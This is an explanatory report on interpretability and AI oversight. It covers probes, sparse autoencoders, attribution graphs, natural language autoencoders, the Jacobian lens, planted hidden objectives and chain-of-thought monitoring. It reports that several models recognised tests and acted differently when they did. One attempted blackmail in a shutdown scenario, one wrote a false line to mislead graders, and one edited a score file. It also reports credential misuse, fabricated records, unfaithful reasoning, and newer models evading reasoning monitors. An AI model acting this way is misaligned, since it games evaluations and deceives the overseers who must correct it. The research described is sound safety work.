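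Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings carry over from toy networks to real ones, and they suspected that the neat pentagons were partly peculiar to their set-up. Still, the toy networks show that training can produce superposition without anyone intending it, and that if it does, we should expect to see jumbled neurons.

### No answer key

Elhage and colleagues could check their explanation because they had chosen the five features themselves. They had to invent the data because nobody has a list of the true features of a real model. When engineers take apart a rival's software, the rival still has the original code, which a correct reconstruction would match, but a trained network never had such code.

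Every explanation of a network is therefore a hypothesis. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test that proposal, for example by switching a part off and seeing whether the output changes as they predicted. A wrong prediction is strong evidence against the explanation, and a correct one supports it, though another explanation might have predicted the same change.

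Researchers haven't even settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only concepts that people understand count, the definition leaves out patterns that a model has learned but people don't know about, such as a chemical pattern that helps predict how a protein folds. They preferred the third definition, that a feature is something that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, but admitted that this was slightly circular.

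In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one correct level at which to study life. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise judge a division by whether it helps them predict and change what the network does. The lack of a known correct answer then matters less, because an explanation can be useful without being the only right one. But this does little to help someone who wants to know that a model has no dangerous tendencies, since a division that is useful for one purpose may hide what matters for another.

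Williams and colleagues also observe that an output often results from many small routines interacting in complex ways, each of which proved useful across many tasks. If 5,000 such routines each pushed an answer slightly one way or the other, an account of the ten strongest would be short but might leave out most of the cause. A complete account would be too long to use. The clock network had a short explanation, but it had only one task. Researchers may one day understand every part of a large model and still be unable to explain briefly why it did something.

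### Why testing does not fill the gap

Developers might not need an explanation if they could test a model's behaviour thoroughly enough, but even thousands of tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of its tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The tests therefore make a higher rate unlikely but can't rule out a lower one, and a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Agents regularly run into situations that nobody thought to test, and testers may be unable to create the most dangerous ones safely.

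An AI system's behaviour is also poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares testing for deception this way to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. You may learn something from how he answers, but you wouldn't rely on it.

The comparison is fair only if models can tell a test from ordinary use, and increasingly they can, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published measurements from a stage of training that OpenAI's model o3 went through before any safety training. When o3 was tested on whether it would behave as intended, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned that this looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya stress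 that this stage contained no such tests, so o3 hadn't simply learned to recognise them from practice. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero. But o3 reasoned more and more about scoring and supervision in both kinds of test, probably because thinking about how a task is scored helps a model score well.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, although Anthropic's improvement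 is partly due to comparing a small model with larger ones.

These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice while working. The scores also depend partly on writing style. In a separate comparison of six models, all six rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and such differences came mainly from how the models wrote rather than from the tasks users set.

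*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models showed almost no evaluation awareness until a few months before June 2026, when they were close to American models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also says that Claude Mythos 5's writing doesn't always show this awareness, so counting mentions underestimates it.

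Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. On 11 November 2026 a forum user tested whether it does with Claude Fable 5.2, using an artificial task that tempts models to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task. Only the change to the instructions that had seemed most telling in earlier work was tried, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

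A larger comparison found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases, against 5 to 24% of real ones, yet they behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They often misjudged what the test was for, succeeding 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result suggests that evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, not only safer. Mistaken beliefs can also do damage outside tests,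 as when Mythos 5 convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation.

More realistic tests are the natural remedy, but they go out of date. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that a setting which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even when a test replays a real conversation, a model can recognize it as a test from small inconsistencies in the simulated replies from its tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for faults. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such findings are real evidence of faults, but when auditors find nothing, they may only have looked in the wrong place.

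Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a case in which good test results do little to show why a model behaved well. In the test, o3 had to record values that exceeded a permitted limit, and its instructions pushed it hard toward a goal that honest records would harm. Near the end of its training for ability, it misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts and reasoned about scoring or supervision in 54.9%. In the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have come to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the scorer. Either kind of model would pass the test, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell them apart.

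## How much can researchers read inside a model today?

A model that ignores a scorer and a model that still considers it but has stopped writing about it can pass the same tests, but their activations should differ. Researchers can read activations in several ways. The simplest method gives a yes-or-no answer to one question chosen in advance, and the most ambitious produces paragraphs of English about whatever the model represents. Fuller answers are harder to check. Most of the 2026 results also come from Anthropic researchers studying the company's own models, whose weights are secret, so outsiders can repeat the experiments only on other models.

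### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations as its input. To build one for deception, researchers record a model's activations in cases where it deceived somebody and in cases where it didn't. They then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

score = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations, and the w's and b are the numbers the researchers fit. A positive score means yes. Computing the score takes about as much arithmetic as a single unit of the network performs, so a company can run a probe on every word a model processes.

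Probes can recover information that nobody deliberately put into a model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model that learned chess only from written lists of moves. Its activations contained a map of the board and an estimate of the opponent's Elo rating.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that colleagues had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to misbehave. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored a random triggered case higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. This is impressive for such a crude tool, but training in a trigger may leave an unusually clear trace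 that a deceptive habit that arose by accident might not leave.

A probe also detects only what its builders thought to look for, and they need examples with known answers to build it. Nobody has a large collection of real cases in which an advanced model secretly worked against its developers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use, so even an accurate probe may mislead.

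When deception is rare, even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In 10,000 answers, it would flag about one deceptive answer and 100 honest ones. About 99% of its alarms would be false, though it would still be useful for choosing which answers to examine more closely.

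### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation x as a list of feature strengths, f₁ to f_m, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The list has far more entries than the activation has numbers, but the training pushes nearly all of them to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

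‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and no strength is below zero. The first term penalises bad rebuilding. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. Because most concepts are absent from most sentences, a list with few active entries has a good chance of separating concepts that the model stores on top of each other. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most and give it a label.

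The training objective rewards short descriptions, which can be wrong. In the pentagon network, which stored five features in two numbers, A and C together at full strength produce a point on B's arrow, at 0.62 of its length. An autoencoder that had learned all five arrows correctly could rebuild this point from A and C, with a total strength of 2, or from B alone, with a strength of 0.62. The penalty is smaller for B alone, so the objective favours that description even though B is absent. Such exact coincidences should be much rarer in a real model with thousands of dimensions, but a perfect reconstruction still doesn't prove that the listed features are the ones the model uses.

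In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers held it at a high value, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. This showed that the method worked on a commercial model and that some features affected its behaviour. But roughly two-thirds of the features in the largest set never became active in a large sample of text. And if Amodei is right that even a small commercial model may hold a billion concepts, 30 million would be 3% of them.

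Expectations fell in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on these features did worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The result was disappointing because a good list of a model's concepts ought to help detect such requests. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for suggesting what to look for, and other methods build on them.

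### Attribution graphs

A list of active concepts doesn't explain how one leads to another. Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to show these links for a single answer. To make a graph, they replace parts of the model with a substitute built from sparse features, then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the next word.

In their best-known example, a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The sentence doesn't mention Texas, so reaching the answer, Austin, takes two steps. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the model used alongside the two-step reasoning. The researchers checked their account by replacing the Texas features with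 features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is the most detailed kind of explanation available for a large model, and it is supported by an intervention as well as a correlation. But the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. Auditors with the same success rate would fail to get a satisfying account of about three in four of the worrying answers they investigated. Even a successful graph covers only one answer to one prompt.

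### Natural language autoencoders

Both of these methods produce a collection of features that somebody must then interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model describe the activations in words. They start with copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

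Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations accurately. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error L is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the share of variation explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activation. If V is 10 and L is 3, the score is 0.7. Their pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

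Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee a true explanation. The two copies might have developed a private code, as some early attempts did when they produced garbled text that still worked. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model might be thinking as it read a passage. They also paraphrased the finished explanations and translated them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well with these versions, so it was apparently relying on the ordinary meaning of the text. But the explanations sound like plausible thoughts partly because both copies were first trained on another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases.

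The method has led to discoveries that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

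The explanations also have some connection to what the model does next. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This steered the verse as intended about half the time, though some of the resulting verses were odd.

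### Unspoken awareness of tests

The method's most important use so far has been detecting evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random points in Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

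The 26% figure depends heavily on the choice of 50 points, so it doesn't show that Claude believed it was in a test 26% of the time. If each explanation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware even if Claude never was (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). False alarms must be rarer than that in ordinary conversations, but they could be more common in material that looks like an exam. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than Claude openly expressed, because most of the 50 points fell outside the passage where Claude mentioned the test.

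Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. It also rose and fell as expected when they altered the activations associated with being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, but say it isn't calibrated as an estimate of belief.

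The method's main weakness is that it invents details. An explanation of a prompt about a rabbit, for example, may quote a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". General themes are right more often than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring words. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training may not fix the problem. Researchers can catch an invented quotation by rereading the prompt, but they have no text for checking a claim about the model's hidden reasoning. The verbaliser is also a black box, and may add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

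The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so explaining every word of one of the million-word records from the Hugging Face attack would take at least 500 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced a cheaper method that produces single words. The Jacobian lens, named after a table of rates of change in calculus, measures how a tiny change in an activation would affect what the model goes on to say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

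J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over 1,000 passages of text. Each entry of this table gives the average effect of one number at layer ℓ on one number at the final layer, for the current word or a later one. Multiplying an activation by the table, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model could put into words in many situations, and not only in the one at hand.

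The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the list partway through the calculation, and replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of such patterns the J-space. At any moment, the J-space part of an activation consists of at most about 25 word patterns, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

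The model seems to need that small part for some tasks more than others. The researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When the researchers removed the patterns over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions that required two steps of reasoning without writing them out dropped to near zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep track of them internally.

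Another experiment shows that a model can use the same information in one way inside the J-space and in another way outside it. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So the lens can show what information a model has available for reasoning and report without showing how it carries out a practised task.

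Anthropic compares this arrangement to the global workspace theory of the human brain, in which many specialised processes run unconsciously and share a small amount of information through a common channel. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, and think Claude shows many of the features that would indicate some degree of consciousness on a purely functional view. They also describe large differences between Claude and the brain. Signals in the brain keep circulating, whereas a model processes each word in a single pass through its layers, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and all-or-nothing, and they think the evidence for this in Claude is still incomplete. These comparisons don't settle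 whether Claude has experiences, but an auditor doesn't need to know that. The commentary matters for control because they point out that people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour, and that the J-space may have the same limitation.

### What independent checks found

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and finds the experiments that swap one concept for another the best evidence. His team reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. For some prompts, however, swapping the intermediate step (France, say) was only about as effective as swapping the final answer (Paris). That result also fits a simpler explanation,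 in which the model combines a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital city, without taking two separate steps. Nanda thinks this explanation unlikely because in Anthropic's own experiments the intermediate swap worked clearly better in the middle layers.

He regards the lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. It has one pattern per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears only as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The lens also shows which concepts are present, but not how the model computed them.

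A commenter on Nanda's review tested the lens on a smaller Qwen model that followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at identifying responses that used a hint, where 0.5 is chance. A method that analysed only which words appeared scored 0.690, and the lens's lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. This is one informal test, but it is fair to expect a tool for reading activations to tell us more than the text does.

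The blackmail scenario shows both the promise of the lens and how hard its results are to interpret. Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written a word, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and later "leverage" and "threat". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the patterns for single words that suggest a test, such as "fake" and "scenario", and repeated the 180 runs. Open statements that this was a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

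Nanda objects that removing these patterns may only have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, which would itself affect what it did next. But he still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail even in the original runs where it didn't mention a test. At the 7% rate seen after the patterns were removed, we would expect nearly four attempts in those roughly 52 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2% if the runs were independent. So recognising the test without saying so probably influenced the model. It wasn't the only reason for the good behaviour, since the model still refused in 167 of the 180 altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

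### Searching for a planted objective

A more direct test of these tools is to hide a fault in a model and ask people to find it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favored recipes with chocolate, and a more harmful one penalized advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, and it added chocolate to recipes for that reason.

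Four teams investigated the model knowing nothing about its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The successful teams used methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The experiment shows that access to a model's internals and data can help, but not how much interpretability contributed, because these teams also had the training data and used other methods. In later work by the same company, AI agents doing the audit succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the data for incriminating passages.

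Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that help. Their agents, built from Claude Sonnet 4.6, audited the same model using tools trained only on general text. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the reason behind them.

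This is progress, because developers may not know which data caused a fault, or whether any particular data did. But the best agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on reading the right layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed specific habits but not the idea of pleasing a reward model, and an auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They did this because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change could favour the tool they were testing.

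The Jacobian lens gave a clearer signal on this model. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of responses to all three kinds of prompt the researchers tried, including arithmetic questions. Neither word appeared there in a comparison model without the objective. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have seen them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

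The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly", although nothing in the requests suggested deceit. But many of these words had already appeared after the model had read documents about cheating and before it was trained with rewards on coding tasks. The lens's output may therefore partly reflect what a model has read, and a developer would need other evidence to tell whether the model was disposed to act on it.

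### Interpretability before a model's release

Anthropic now uses interpretability in the audits behind its system cards, the documents AI companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. In the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its natural language explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

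In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during a training task not to use macros, which are reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. Similarly, when Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, the Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

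In each of these cases, a reader of the transcript could see the missing warning, the false line of code or the edited scores without any interpretability. Reading the activations helped explain why the model acted as it did, which matters because a calculation error and a deliberate deception need different fixes. The main exception is unspoken evaluation awareness, which researchers detected through interpretability when the text gave no sign of it.

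### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That date is now close, and Anthropic claims much less in its 2026 papers. It says that natural language autoencoders have meaningfully improved its ability to audit models for hidden motives, but it looks for independent evidence before fully trusting their output. Gurnee and colleagues expect the Jacobian lens to be useful for monitoring but do not claim it would be sufficient. A harmful habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, just as continuing a passage in Spanish does.

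The evidence published so far suggests that Anthropic hasn't reached the goal. A success rate of 12 to 15% on one planted fault is too low to count as reliable detection, although auditors in practice would combine several tools and make many attempts. The summer's incidents also support this conclusion, because security alerts and searches of written records, rather than readings of activations, revealed them.

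The word "most" is harder to test, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems and so nobody can calculate what share of them the methods find. Researchers could estimate that share by hiding many kinds of fault in some models and none in others, then having auditors examine all the models without knowing which are which. Counting the missed faults and false alarms would show how reliable the methods are. Together, the two main papers of 2026 report tests on two models with planted faults.

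## Can an AI's written reasoning be trusted as a view of its thinking?

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators worked out the agents' motives largely from what the agents had written, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Chain of thought is ordinary text, so a person can read it without probes or autoencoders, and a second AI model can read far more of it and flag anything suspicious while the first is still working. If this text reliably showed why a model acts as it does, then even without interpretability research, people would have much of the understanding that the control argument requires.

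A chatbot's answers are poor evidence of its motives, because training rewards answers that look helpful and harmless. However, reasoning models are usually rewarded only for the final result, and the reasoning they write first matters only if it helps to produce that result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their scoring.

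### Why hard tasks need written steps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves only upward through the layers. Each pass through the layers produces one word or part of one, and the results of the last layers can reach the first layers only through that text. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation that must be done in order. A calculation of 1,000 steps then takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine words or parts of words before its answer. The text works as a memory, like the digits a person carries when adding long numbers on paper.

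This shows only that the model must write something, and what it writes could be in a private code. But models learned to write from human language and tend to use words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues therefore think that on hard enough tasks today's models have to put some of their reasoning into text, and that people can normally understand it.

Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't need. A monitor (here, an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags problems) can use this reasoning too, but further training could easily change the tendency. The need for written memory is more dependable, as long as the dangerous tasks are also hard. A long sabotage campaign that has to avoid detection probably is hard, but deleting a database takes one command, and companies are giving agents more and more opportunities to do that kind of damage.

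### What makes the opportunity fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper, argues that monitoring the chain of thought will miss some misbehaviour, like every other known method of oversight, but is promising enough for companies to invest in it alongside their other safeguards. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its four named expert endorsers are Hinton, Samuel Bowman, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever.

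Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning "fragile" because it depends on how companies currently build and train models. Longer training that rewards only results could make the text less readable as English. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which would train the model to write something other than the reasoning it uses. Training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A new design might let models do long calculations without writing anything.

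The 2025 paper "Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that developers measure how readable and informative a model's written reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company might, for example, go back to an earlier version if the reasoning became less informative during training. Some ways of training the chain of thought directly might make models safer, so the paper doesn't recommend protecting it in every case. It also warns that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

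### Do models admit what influenced them?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic researchers tested this by giving models test questions with hints about the answer. If a hint changed a model's answer, the model had evidently used it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. For example, if hints changed 40 answers and the model mentioned the hint in 10 of those cases, its faithfulness rate would be 25%.

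That was the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, reached 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning that they had used the hint.

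The problem also appears without planted hints, which are somewhat artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its two arguments is wrong. If it also changes its line of argument to suit the answer, the argument probably didn't produce the answer. Models trained to reason did better on these tests, but their written reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

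Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes into it. If inserting a mistake into a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

The low rates at which models mention hints may overstate the problem. In a July 2026 conference paper summarised by Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Using a hint also takes hardly any reasoning, so the models had no need to write about it. Hint tests therefore mostly measure what models habitually write down, and are weaker evidence about long tasks, where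 models need a written memory.

### Can a monitor work with an incomplete account?

An AI's written reasoning can leave things out and still be useful for safety, as long as somebody reading it would notice misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

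*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two cheap measurements, which are whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage). *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures a monitor's success directly:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases cleared)

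A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. OpenAI introduced these tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and said that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

But showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the result can't support a general conclusion. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have led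 the monitor to overlook violations. AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), an article on other research, likewise reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

This is a good reason to judge the actions before reading the explanation. An auditor who looks at the accounts before hearing the manager's explanation is less likely to be talked out of a suspicion.

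### Astra and the models after it

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. The models struggled, which is reassuring because a model that can't shape this text on request would presumably find it hard to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

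Six months later, GPT-6 Astra could do this much more often. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra's rate was 60.9% (Financial Express, *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*). OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 as Astra's release began, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to try. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

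OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is also harder to monitor, because a monitor can flag only what it detects. Hypothetically, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. However, most of the evidence that Astra can avoid monitors comes from tests in which researchers asked it to, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra respects limits better than Sol.

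The decline seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. When AISI published those findings on 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

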